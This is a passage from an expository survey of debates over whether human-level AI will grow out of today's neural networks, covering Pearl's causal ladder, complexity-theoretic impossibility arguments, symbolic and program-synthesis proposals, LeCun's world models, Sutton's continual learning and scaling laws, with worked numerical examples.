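Deutsch made a similar case in a 2012 essay, and Goertzel, whose own designs for AGI combine several methods, disagreed with the diagnosis. He replied that the field lacked fast enough hardware, adequate funding and a good way to make its components work together, not a philosophical breakthrough about creativity. Both agree that AGI is possible and that nobody had built it by then. But on Goertzel's account, improving the right kind of component is progress towards AGI, even if the component has no problems of its own to solve.

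### Pearl on observing and intervening

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on reasoning with probabilities, bases his objection on a mathematical limit. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018), he sorts questions into three levels, often called the ladder of causation:

- Association concerns what one observation suggests about another. A shop's records show whether customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss.
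- Intervention concerns what would happen if someone acted. The shop's owner may want to know how sales would change if she doubled the price.
- Counterfactuals concern what would have happened if the past had been different, such as how much Joe would now earn if he had finished college.

Pearl's central claim is that no one can answer a question at one level using only information from a lower one. He argues that machine learning systems fit their settings to observations, which belong to the lowest level, and so cannot reason about actions or explanations, however much data they have.

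Two lamps, X and Y, show why. Each is on half the time, and they are always on or off together. If 1 means on and 0 means off, then P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 1, so anyone who sees that X is on can be certain that Y is on. Suppose someone instead wants to know how likely Y is to be on if she forces X on by connecting it to a battery. Pearl writes that probability as P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), where "do" marks an action rather than an observation.

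The answer depends on wiring she cannot see. In one arrangement, a coin toss decides whether X is on, and X's current switches Y on. Forcing X on then always turns Y on, so the probability is 1. In the other arrangement, a coin toss sets a hidden switch that controls both lamps. Forcing X on does not affect the switch, so the probability that Y is on remains ½. Without the battery, both arrangements produce the same records. A network trained on a billion of those records could predict Y from X perfectly but would have no basis for choosing between 1 and ½.

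The step from intervention to counterfactuals is similar. Suppose a large trial gives a drug to half the patients at random, and half of the patients in each group recover. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure half of the patients and harm the other half, who would have recovered without it. The trial's results would be the same in both cases, but a patient who took the drug and died would have died without it in the first case and lived in the second.

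Pearl's remedy is to give the machine assumptions about what causes what, usually as a diagram of arrows. The diagram determines which calculation to apply to the data. Imagine a set of medical records, this time without a randomised trial, in which half the patients have high blood pressure:

- Among patients with high blood pressure, 80% took a drug. Of those who took it 50% recovered, compared with 30% of those who did not.
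- Among patients with normal blood pressure, 20% took the drug. Of those who took it 90% recovered, compared with 70% of those who did not.

Overall, 58% of the patients who took the drug recovered, compared with 62% of the others, so the drug looks slightly harmful. But suppose the patients' blood pressure was high beforehand and doctors gave the drug mostly to those patients, who were less likely to recover anyway. If nothing else influenced both the treatment and the outcome, the right calculation is

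P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z),

where x is the treatment, y the outcome and z the blood pressure, and the sum runs over both values of z. It gives the recovery rate that would result if everybody took the drug, which is ½ × 50% + ½ × 90% = 70%. If nobody took it, the rate would be ½ × 30% + ½ × 70% = 50%. The drug helps a great deal.

If doctors instead gave the drug at random, and the drug raises blood pressure, then the rise is part of the drug's effect and the original comparison of 58% with 62% is the correct one. The percentages are the same in both cases, and only the direction of an arrow in the diagram has changed. Pearl adds that deep learning excels at estimating the quantities in such a formula from limited data, but he denies that neural networks can learn from observations alone which formula to use.

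This limit is real, but it comes from passive observational data, not from neural networks. A person who only watched the two lamps through a window could not predict what the battery would do either. Anyone who uses this argument to separate deep learning from minds must therefore also show that networks can learn only from passive observations.

Many deep learning systems can learn from the results of their own actions. Pearl himself notes that a child learns the effects of actions by playing with things, and that AI planning programs do so by trying out the actions available to them. AlphaGo Zero learned from the results of its own moves. A language model that can run programs can do a small experiment by changing one line of code, running the program again and comparing the results. Such a system could connect the battery to lamp X, and the two arrangements would then produce different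 records.

Text is a less obvious source of information about interventions. The sentence "she forced the first lamp on and the second stayed dark" describes an experiment, and a network that learns to predict it has learned from the experiment's result. Medical journals, repair manuals and cookery books are full of such reports, along with causal claims people have already worked out. In 2018 Pearl wrote that no learning machine in operation could answer a question like "What if we ban cigarettes?" unless it had encountered that intervention before. A current language model can draw on published studies of smoking bans and tobacco taxes. It may still reason badly about an action nobody has described, and its training text also contains plenty of false causal claims. Pearl's theorem doesn't settle whether the model reasons well, because that depends on what the network has learned.

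In a 2018 interview with Quanta Magazine, *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, Pearl called the achievements of deep learning "just curve fitting" and said he would next like to see a robot scientist that could plan an experiment and answer an open scientific question. If a system did this using a network it had trained on observations, text and its own experiments, without any causal diagram from its designers, that would be strong evidence against the view that networks cannot get beyond association.

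Pearl also imagined a team of football-playing robots that tell one another "You should have done better", which compares what happened with what could have happened. Any chatbot can now write that sentence, so the words alone prove little. Pearl partly anticipated this, saying that the first sign would be communication and the next would be that the robots played better football.

Pearl thinks human-level AI is possible. He told Quanta Magazine that people would first program models of the world into machines, perhaps within ten years, and that machines would later propose and test such models themselves. His argument therefore supports adding something to networks at least as much as it supports abandoning them.

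### Whether human behaviour is too hard to learn

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes a much stronger claim. It accepts for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation, so a program with human abilities could exist in principle. But it argues that finding such a program by learning from data is intractable, meaning the work required grows impossibly fast as situations become more complex.

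Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*². For *n* = 100, that is 10,000 steps. A method that needs 2ⁿ steps would take more than 10³⁰, which would keep a computer running at 10¹⁸ steps a second busy for about 40,000 years.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them. The examples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented. She has to find a program under some length limit that responds to situations as people might. Each situation is described by a string of 0s and 1s of length *n*.

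They also set a very low standard for success. Suppose there are 1,000 possible responses to a situation, and people might give any of ten. A random guess is then human-like 1% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's program only has to beat guessing by a margin that does not shrink too quickly as *n* grows, and her method is allowed to fail on most attempts. They set the standard low to make the result more convincing, because if meeting it is intractable, learning to behave very much like a person must be at least as hard.

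Their proof connects her task to a puzzle already known to be hard. In the puzzle, each example is a string of *n* bits with a label of 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program is guaranteed to give the right label every time, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the solver must find out which. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is intractable, given the standard assumption that there is no fast way to solve the large family of problems called NP-hard.

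Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast method that always worked. Anyone could use it to solve the puzzle:

1. Treat each string as a situation and its label as the human response.
2. Run her method several times to obtain several candidate programs.
3. Test each candidate on fresh examples.
4. If the best candidate clearly beats a coin toss, conclude that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, conclude that no short program works.

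If a perfect program exists, her method must find a program that performs better than chance, and if no short program works, it cannot. The procedure would therefore solve an intractable problem quickly. This is a contradiction, so no such method exists.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, or even a substantial part of one, such as the capacity for language. They call present systems "decoys" and warn psychologists against using them as models of thought. *The New Associationism* (2026) instead treats AI systems as a possible model of how people learn, while granting that they train on far more data than any person encounters and fail in ways that people do not.

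The proof has a gap. As Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Dr. Ingenia's task was to learn from examples of human behaviour. The puzzle instead allows any examples that a computer can generate efficiently. The contradiction therefore shows only that no fast method can learn every such pattern. A method could still learn human behaviour, which is one particular pattern, while failing on others.

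Guerzhoy illustrates the problem by replacing human behaviour with the labelled photographs from ImageNet, the collection used in the 2012 contest described in the previous section. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that sorting those photographs is intractable, yet a network learned to do it. He also gives a simpler example, deciding whether an image is brighter or darker than a fixed level, which is plainly learnable. The proof can't be specifically about minds, because it would rule out these tasks too.

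Structure makes learning possible in such cases. Photographs contain edges, surfaces and objects, and chess players follow the rules of chess. Every learning method also has an inductive bias, meaning that it finds some patterns more easily than others. Convolutional networks, the kind that won the ImageNet contest, apply the same small detectors all over an image, which suits photographs because an object looks much the same wherever it appears. Children's learning also suggests that the bias matters, because they learn to behave like people within a few years, from far too little experience for a learner with no built-in tendencies.

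A defender of the theorem could reply that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones with unpredictable results, so human behaviour must contain patterns that no method can learn. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads, and notes that learning may become easier if the examples include the intermediate steps people write down. Some human outputs are unpredictable, such as a message encrypted with a secret random key. But another person could not predict the message either, so a machine could fail to predict it and still reach human level.

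Van Rooij and colleagues maintain that existing systems fail to meet even the proof's low standard, but that standard is low enough to allow a rough check. Next-token prediction has the form of Dr. Ingenia's task if the preceding text counts as the situation and the next token as the response. Suppose a model has 100,000 tokens to choose from and ten of them would continue a sentence naturally. A random guess would pick one of those ten once in 10,000 attempts, and current language models do far better, even after thousands of words of context. This suggests that human writing is not one of the patterns on which learning fails, though it does not refute the theorem, which is about what happens as *n* grows without limit, and writing text is only part of human behaviour.

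Evidence could still support their conclusion. If the intractability applied to human behaviour, the performance of trained systems should fall towards chance as situations become more complex, whatever the method and amount of training. Steady performance on longer and more complicated tasks would be evidence against their conclusion. The authors write that people who find an AI very human-like "are not testing it critically enough". That is sometimes good advice, but as a general rule it would let them dismiss any evidence against their claim. Researchers would do better to agree on the tests in advance.

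Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human-level AI intractable, not that it is feasible. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour precisely and show that this behaviour in particular is hard to learn, even for a method whose biases suit it.

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue on different grounds that AGI is mathematically impossible. They claim that a computer can only run a model of something, and that nobody can obtain an adequate model of a system as complex as a person in a changing environment. They emphasise that such systems are non-ergodic, which roughly means that averages do not show what will happen along any one path.

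Landgrebe and Smith illustrate this with a repeated gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. A player who starts with £100 may have £225, £90, £90 or £36 after two rounds. The average is £110.25, but three of the four equally likely outcomes are losses, and nearly everyone who plays for long enough is ruined. They think learning from data fails for a related reason, because human life keeps producing situations that differ from those in any training set.

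People cope with new situations although they can learn only from past experience, which does not guarantee success in a changing world. Human-level AI should not need a guarantee either. It also does not require a model of a human brain, just as AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without simulating him. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that Go, unlike conversation or most work, has fixed rules. They count open-ended dialogue and spontaneous adaptation among the abilities that machines cannot reproduce, so a machine that adapted as well as people do through months of unfamiliar work would be strong evidence against them. They do not accept high benchmark scores as such evidence, partly because test questions often leak into training data.

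### Darwiche on networks as fitted functions

In 2017 the computer scientist Adnan Darwiche defended a milder version of the separate-enterprise view, which did not rule out networks matching human abilities. He argued that networks had reproduced separate abilities, such as recognising objects and speech, by fitting a function to each. In his view, this revealed more about the tasks than about minds, because some tasks that seem to require understanding had turned out to correspond to functions simple enough for a network to learn.

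He contrasted this with building a model of how something works. Suppose blowing air into a balloon raises a lever resting on top of it. With enough measurements, someone can fit a function that predicts the lever's height from the amount of air. If a child pinches the balloon, the function gives the wrong answer, because pinching was not one of its inputs. A person who understands the mechanism can work out roughly what will happen without having seen it.

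Darwiche also thought that researchers had quietly changed what they counted as success. Early machine translation researchers wanted to build programs that would understand a text, and they measured how far the results fell short of perfection. Someone who reads a foreign web page today is happy with any translation that gives the gist. A program can be very useful by that standard without being much closer to the original goal, so commercial success may be a poor measure of progress towards human-level AI.

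Darwiche's description fitted the networks of 2017 better than it fits language models. One language model can translate, summarise, write programs and answer questions, although its developers fitted a single function, from a stretch of text to the next token. His framework allows for this, because he accepted that some function captures any behaviour, intelligent or not. The open questions for him were whether the function was compact enough for a network to represent and whether anyone could learn it from the available data. The difference between automating tasks and building a mind is then partly a difference in the size of the function.

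Darwiche gave Go as a test case, and wrote that nobody yet knew whether a fitted function could play competitively without AlphaGo's search. AlphaGo Zero's network soon played strongly without search, but this was only a partial answer because search had helped train it. The result counts against a strict division between fitted functions and tasks that seem to need reasoning. It also fits his main recommendation, to combine learned functions with explicit models.

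## The view that something must be added to today's networks

Many researchers expect human-level AI to contain trained neural networks but doubt that today's language models will reach human level by growing larger. They disagree about what is missing. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants explicit symbols, and François Chollet, who created a well-known test of machine reasoning, wants systems that search for programs. Yann LeCun wants networks that learn to predict the physical world, and Richard Sutton wants networks that keep learning from the results of their own actions.

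### Marcus on symbols and variables

The case for symbols goes back to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who pointed out in 1988 that anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John". Philosophers call this systematicity, and *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought* notes that much of the discussion has been about whether neural networks can explain it.

A symbolic program has this property automatically. It represents the thought as a relation, loves(*x*, *y*), where *x* and *y* are variables, or placeholders that anything of the right kind can fill. A program that can put John in the first place and Mary in the second can also put them in the opposite order. A network might instead use one neuron for "John loves Mary" and a different neuron for "Mary loves John", and nothing about neurons and weights requires a network with one to have the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn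 thought a theory of the mind should explain why people who can think one of these thoughts can always think the other.

A copying task that Marcus devised in the 1990s shows what variables add. A simple network is trained to repeat four-digit binary numbers that all end in 0, such as 0110 and 1010. When shown 0111, most people would answer 0111, but the network answers 0110. Training changes each weight in proportion to the error multiplied by the weight's input. The last input digit was always 0 in training, so the weight connecting it to the last output digit never changed. A program with the rule "output *x*" would copy any digit, because the variable *x* can stand for either 0 or 1.

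Engineers can solve this problem by making all four positions share the same weights, so that what the network learns about the first digit also applies to the last. Marcus could answer that the shared weights serve as a variable, and that a person had to build them in.

Lake and Baroni (2023) took up the challenge in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They used meta-learning, or learning how to learn, training a standard network on a changing stream of small tasks that reward combining familiar parts in new ways. One task might show that "zup" means a red dot, "wib" means a blue dot and "zup mot" means three red dots, and then ask for "wib mot". If the words mean something else in the next task, memorising them doesn't help, and the network has to learn how to work out new combinations.

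Lake and Baroni also gave people tasks of this kind and compared their responses with those of seven models. Only the network trained by meta-learning matched people in both systematicity and flexibility. The symbolic models were perfectly systematic but too rigid to behave like people, while other neural networks were flexible but unsystematic. This is good evidence against the claim that ordinary networks cannot learn to be systematic. But the researchers chose training tasks that rewarded systematicity, so the result does not show how systematic a language model becomes by training on ordinary text.

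Defenders of Fodor and Pylyshyn have another argument, which *Systematicity redux* presents as a dilemma. If networks cannot explain systematic thought, they are inadequate as a theory of the mind. If they explain it by implementing a system of symbols, they are not an alternative to the symbolic theory. This is a serious problem for a psychologist who wants to replace that theory, but it matters much less to an engineer, because a network that learned to implement symbols would still be a trained neural network.

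Marcus wrote in 2018 that deep learning should remain as one tool among many, and he has never proposed discarding networks. He favours neurosymbolic AI, which combines networks with symbolic programs. In Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, for instance, a language model suggests adding a point or line to a diagram, and a symbolic program derives everything that follows from the rules of geometry. If the program does not reach the required conclusion, the model suggests another addition. The symbolic program ensures that every step of the proof is valid.

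Marcus now counts some commercial products as neurosymbolic too. One is Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, which lets a language model read, edit and run software on a programmer's computer. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus described its core as largely a set of if-then rules, with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. He concluded in April 2026 that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. The following month, Marcus (2026) called the spread of such tools "absolute vindication" of what he had argued for 30 years.

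Marcus is right that symbolic software is essential to these products, but he has not shown that it caused their improvement. To test that, someone would have to run the same surrounding software with older and newer models, and the same model with and without that software. A language model from 2020 would almost certainly write very poor software inside Claude Code, however good the if-then rules were, so improvement in the network must account for a good part of the difference.

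The software engineer Marc Brooker (2025) argues instead that giving models programming languages and logic solvers is compatible with Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", which holds that general methods using ever more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. He says these tools contain what computer science has discovered about the world, rather than an engineer's theory of how people think. A supporter of scaling can therefore accept the facts Marcus cites about Claude Code.

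Symbols inside a mind also differ from symbols in its tools. An accountant who uses a spreadsheet relies on exact symbolic rules, but we learn nothing from the spreadsheet about how her brain works. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about the mind itself, so the success of tool-using models supports Marcus's engineering advice more than it supports their theory. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus called the combination of neural networks and symbolic tools "just a starting point" and said that Claude Code still makes plenty of mistakes and is obviously not AGI.

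### Chollet on learning new skills efficiently

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. By this definition, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can make a system skilled by supplying enough training examples or building in enough knowledge. If two people with the same background play a card game equally well, but one learned it in three evenings and the other in three years, Chollet would call the faster learner more intelligent.

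His ARC puzzles are meant to test this ability. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024) says that deep learning is not enough to beat the test and proposes adding program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that reproduces all the examples.

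The difficulty is the number of possible programs. Suppose there are 50 basic operations, such as "rotate the grid" or "change red to blue", and the right program has five steps. There are 50⁵, or about 312 million, sequences to try. If a neural network uses the grids to pick five plausible operations for each step, only 5⁵, or 3,125, sequences remain. The computer can run them all and keep those that turn each example grid into its partner exactly. Turing Post describes the plan as using the network to narrow the search and recognize patterns, and program synthesis to reason and abstract. AlphaGo used networks in much the same way to narrow its search for moves.

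A program found this way can apply exactly to a new grid after only two or three examples, without changing the network's weights. But the search fails if the network excludes an operation that the solution needs. The search also depends on being able to check a candidate, which is easy for coloured grids but hard for a letter of condolence. A language model that writes a program, runs it on the examples and revises it already does something similar.

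The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI* reports that Chollet left Google after ten years and founded a laboratory called Ndea with Knoop to combine deep learning with program synthesis. According to Summify's *François Chollet*, an automated summary of a later interview, he now presents program synthesis as a new branch of machine learning that could come closer to optimal learning than deep learning does. The summary also describes scaling language models as possibly "suboptimal" and notes that agents trained by reinforcement learning had already saturated the second version of ARC.

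The claim that scaling is suboptimal is weaker than the claim that deep learning is not enough. An inefficient method can still reach its goal if people are willing to pay for it. But efficiency matters to human-level AI in one respect. A person can learn a new job from a few weeks of experience, and a system that needed millions of examples for each new job would not match that, however well it eventually performed.

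### LeCun on predicting the world

LeCun accepts that language models are useful. He told Wired that they were becoming very good at writing code, but that this was "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all", as The News' *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports. He left Meta in November 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs) to build an alternative.

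One of his arguments compares two quantities of data. A large language model may train on about 3 × 10¹³ tokens, at roughly three bytes each, which comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes and is close to all the good public text available. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. If the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second, the child has received

57.6 million × 2 million ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

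through sight alone. A small child has therefore taken in about as much data as the largest language models, and LeCun concludes that text is too narrow a source for human-level intelligence.

The comparison is a useful reminder that the internet's text is not an enormous amount of data by biological standards. But the number of bytes does not measure how much anyone can learn from them. A child who stares at a wall for an hour receives as many bytes as one who watches somebody cook, and what a child sees changes little from one moment to the next. Children blind from birth receive none of this visual data, yet they learn to speak and reason. Text also condenses much of what people have learned by looking.

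LeCun's other argument is about what a network should predict. Much of what a camera records is unpredictable in detail, such as the movement of leaves in the wind. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, so that a particular pixel will be either 1 or 0. If a network predicts the value *p*, its average squared error is

½(1 − *p*)² + ½*p*²,

which is smallest at *p* = ½. The network does best by predicting a grey smear in both places, a picture of something that never happens. Developers of video generators have ways around this, but a generator must still produce every leaf.

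LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, makes its predictions about a summary of the scene. A network called an encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, which is its representation. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, describe a recent version by researchers at AMI Labs and several universities, including LeCun. One step of training works as follows:

1. The encoder turns the current image into a representation, say (3, 5).
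2. A second network, the predictor, receives this representation and the action about to take place, and predicts the next representation, say (3.2, 4.9).
3. The encoder turns the actual next image into a representation, say (3, 4.7).
4. The training program adds up the squared differences, 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, and gradient descent adjusts both networks to reduce this error.

Because the encoder also learns, it can reduce the error by leaving out whatever the predictor cannot predict. It could also represent every image as (0, 0). The predictor would then always be right, but the representations would be useless, a failure researchers call collapse. Zhang and colleagues prevent it by adding a penalty that makes the representations of different images spread out.

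To plan, the system encodes the present scene and a picture of the goal. It uses the predictor to test sequences of actions, picks the one whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal, carries out the first part and observes the scene again. Working with representations makes planning much faster. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, reports that Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC needed about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with about four minutes for a system that generated pixels.

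Errors build up when a system plans many small steps ahead. Zhang and colleagues therefore stacked several JEPAs. Each level predicts farther ahead than the one below and sets intermediate goals for it. In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot reached its goal in 18% of attempts with one level and 73% with three, and the three-level system used less computation for planning. The higher levels retained the robot's position but not the details of its leg movements, although nobody had specified which information mattered.

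LeCun's theory predicts this selective forgetting, but the networks showed little of it in tasks where a robot handled objects. A three-level system also did poorly at pushing a block, probably because it had too little training data. Zhang and colleagues compared their system only with other JEPA-type models, so the experiment supports one way of building world models over another but does not compare world models with language models.

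Scaling seems to help JEPAs as well. For *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Meta trained JEPAs with 22 million to 8 billion weights. They derived a formula from the models with up to 2 billion weights, and it closely predicted the errors of the larger ones. The larger models also generally controlled a real robot arm better. However, the formula suggested that the models were near the lowest error they could reach with the current data and training method. LeCun therefore disagrees with the builders of language models mostly about what to scale.

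AMI Labs has published little. It announced in March 2026 that it had raised $1.03 billion, and LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* observed that it had neither a product nor a research result. The forecasting service FutureSearch (2026) reported that by mid-November the company still had not announced a model or an official benchmark result. The evidence so far comes from academic papers by LeCun and his colleagues. The headline of Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), which covers a group of those papers from May, describes current models as brittle.

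LeCun's case is stronger for robots than for office work. AMI Labs acknowledges on its website that generative networks have been "astonishingly successful" with language. One reason is that text consists of separate tokens. If a ball could roll left or right, a language model can give each word a probability of ½ without blurring the two outcomes together. LeCun would say that intellectual work also depends on understanding the physical world, which is plausible for a surgeon or an engineer but less obvious for a mathematician. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, has called world models and language models "complementary", according to FutureSearch.

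### Sutton on learning from experience

In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that language models learn in the wrong way, because they imitate what people would say instead of learning from the results of their own actions. A cook who puts too much salt in a soup tastes it and uses less next time, whereas a language model learns from recipes how much salt a person would probably write down. Sutton also thinks that intelligence requires a goal, because without one there is no way to tell a better action from a worse one. He does not think predicting the next token is the right kind of goal.

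In a reply published the following month, Patel described imitation as reinforcement learning in which each episode lasts one token, according to a transcript from the Dwarkesh Podcast. The model "acts" by choosing a token and earns a reward if it matches the text. But this reward depends on what somebody wrote, not on whether it was true or worked, so the comparison does not remove Sutton's objection. Patel's better point is that imitation can prepare a model to learn from real outcomes. Developers already train reasoning models in this order, first by imitation and then on outcomes.

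That training usually ends before the public uses the model, and the model's weights stay fixed afterwards. If a user explains her company's filing system on Monday, the explanation is part of the model's input for that conversation. A new conversation on Tuesday won't include it unless other software has saved it. Continual learning means continuing to learn from new experience without losing what one already knows, as an employee does. A model with fixed weights cannot do this by itself.

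Developers cannot simply keep training a network while it is in use, because learning something new may overwrite something it learned earlier. Suppose a neuron with two inputs has the weights 1 and 1, and correctly outputs 2 when both inputs are 1. It is then trained to output 0 when the inputs are 1 and 0. This training lowers the first weight to 0 but leaves the second unchanged, because the second input is 0. The neuron now gets the new example right, but its output for the old one has fallen from 2 to 1. Training on both examples together would have produced the weights 0 and 2, which are correct for both, but training on the new example alone never raises the second weight. Researchers call this loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old examples with new ones helps, but repeating much of a language model's training after every working day would be extremely expensive.

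Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview published by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Sutton says that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence and that forgetting is "totally curable". His proposed solution draws on continual backpropagation, a version of the usual training method that keeps resetting a small number of little-used neurons so that the network remains able to learn. He and Javed want a network with a trillion weights that keeps learning on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. This is still an ambition, and keeping a network able to learn new things does not by itself ensure that it retains the old ones.

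Other people doubt that the network itself has to change. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* argues that continual learning can be a property of the whole system. For example, a model could write down a company's filing rules on Monday and read its notes on Tuesday. This works well for facts and instructions, but probably less well for skills that are hard to put into words, such as playing tennis. How far notes can replace changes to the weights is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between jobs.

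LeCun's approach faces the same difficulty. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, points out that world models also usually keep their weights fixed during use, and that their plans can fail when conditions differ from those in training. The paper proposes a world model that adapts.

### A dispute about training more than lineage

LeCun and Sutton, who are among the best-known critics of language models, both propose systems that are themselves trained neural networks, although people sometimes cite them as evidence that deep learning is a dead end. The encoder and predictors in LeCun's H-JEPA are largely transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and they learn by gradient descent. Sutton wants to keep backpropagation and improve it. If either man succeeds, human-level AI will consist mainly of deep neural networks whose abilities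 come from adjusting many weights through experience. It would share components and working principles with today's systems, even if it contained no language model.

Marcus and Chollet give networks a smaller role. The systems they propose would share components with current ones but get some of their most important abilities from explicit symbols or program search. If they are right, human-level AI will descend from both neural networks and symbolic AI.

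A survey for the 2025 presidential panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, suggests that many researchers doubted scaling would lead to AGI. In the panel's report, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed, as quoted in *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*. Of the 475 respondents, 67% were academics and 19% worked for companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. The Decoder reports that 60% thought at least half of the methods needed for human-like thinking would have to be symbolic.

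These answers support Marcus's position more than one might expect from the recent success of neural networks. But the report appeared in March 2025, before much of the progress in reasoning models and tool use, and people at the companies training the largest models were probably a small part of the sample. Respondents may also have interpreted "current AI approaches" differently, with some regarding reinforcement learning on top of a language model as scaling and others as a new method. Someone who agreed with LeCun could have answered "very unlikely" while expecting human-level AI to be a neural network, so we cannot assume that the 76% see deep learning as a separate enterprise.

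## The view that larger and better-trained networks are enough

Some of the people who built the first very large language models have been much more optimistic about scaling than most respondents to the 2025 survey, who doubted that it would yield AGI. These optimists believe that training networks on data and rewards is a general way of producing intelligence, and that the remaining work is mostly to apply it with more computing power, more data and better training signals. If they are right, human-level AI will descend from current networks about as directly as one technology can descend from another.

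### "The Bitter Lesson"

Many supporters start from Richard Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods eventually outperform those that rely on built-in human knowledge, and he explained this by the falling cost of computing. Available computing power hardly changes during a single project, so adding human knowledge looks like the best way to improve a program. Over a few decades, computing power grows enormously, and a method that cannot use it falls behind. Sutton later became a critic of language models.

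In chess, many researchers had tried to program in a human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed the same course twenty years later, with learning from self-play added. In a speech recognition competition sponsored by the Pentagon's research agency in the 1970s, statistical systems beat programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Vision researchers used to write programs that looked for edges and particular shapes, but modern networks learn their own features and perform much better.

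Sutton concluded that researchers should stop building in their own ideas about space, objects or other minds, and should build only methods that can discover such things.

This record is impressive because experts in all of these fields had worked for years on the approach that lost. But success in each field was easy to measure, which made it easy for search or learning to improve. Whether a program gives wise advice is harder to measure. The essay recommends search as well as learning, so it does not single out neural networks. Language models are also an awkward example of its lesson, because Sutton wanted machines that make their own discoveries rather than contain ours.

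### Scaling laws

Sutton did not estimate how much a given increase in computing power would help. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured this for next-token prediction in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Most of them worked at OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, guided the project. They trained networks ranging from 768 weights to 1.5 billion and tested them on text the networks had not seen.

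Their measure of error, the loss, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. The loss would be 0 if the network always gave the right token a probability of 1, and about 0.69 if that probability were always ½.

The loss fell along a power law as networks grew. Each doubling of the number of weights multiplied the loss by about 0.95, provided there was enough data and training, so going from one million weights to two million helped by the same proportion as going from 500 million to a billion. Kaplan and colleagues could make the network much deeper and narrower, or shallower and wider, with only a slight effect on the loss. Developers could therefore expect steady improvement without a new idea at every step.

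OpenAI then released GPT-3, which was more than ten times larger than any earlier network. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern admitted to having expected diminishing returns, like most people, and to being surprised when the benefits of size continued. Gwern's strong version of the hypothesis is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so much varied data.

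A pure power law cannot hold forever, because it would eventually predict a loss of almost zero. Nobody can be certain which word will follow "She opened the", however much they know. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, therefore used a formula with a floor, which they fitted to the results of more than 400 training runs:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

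Here *L* is the loss, *N* the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. The second term is the extra loss that comes from the limited size of the network, and the third is the extra loss that comes from limited training. The published constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28. For a network with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives

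1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

With ten times more weights and ten times more tokens, it gives

1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81.

Computation is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so this improvement requires about 100 times as much. It raises the typical probability that the network gives to the right token only from about 14% to 16%, but it removes half of the loss that an ideal predictor would avoid. Another hundredfold increase in computation would bring the loss to about 1.75.

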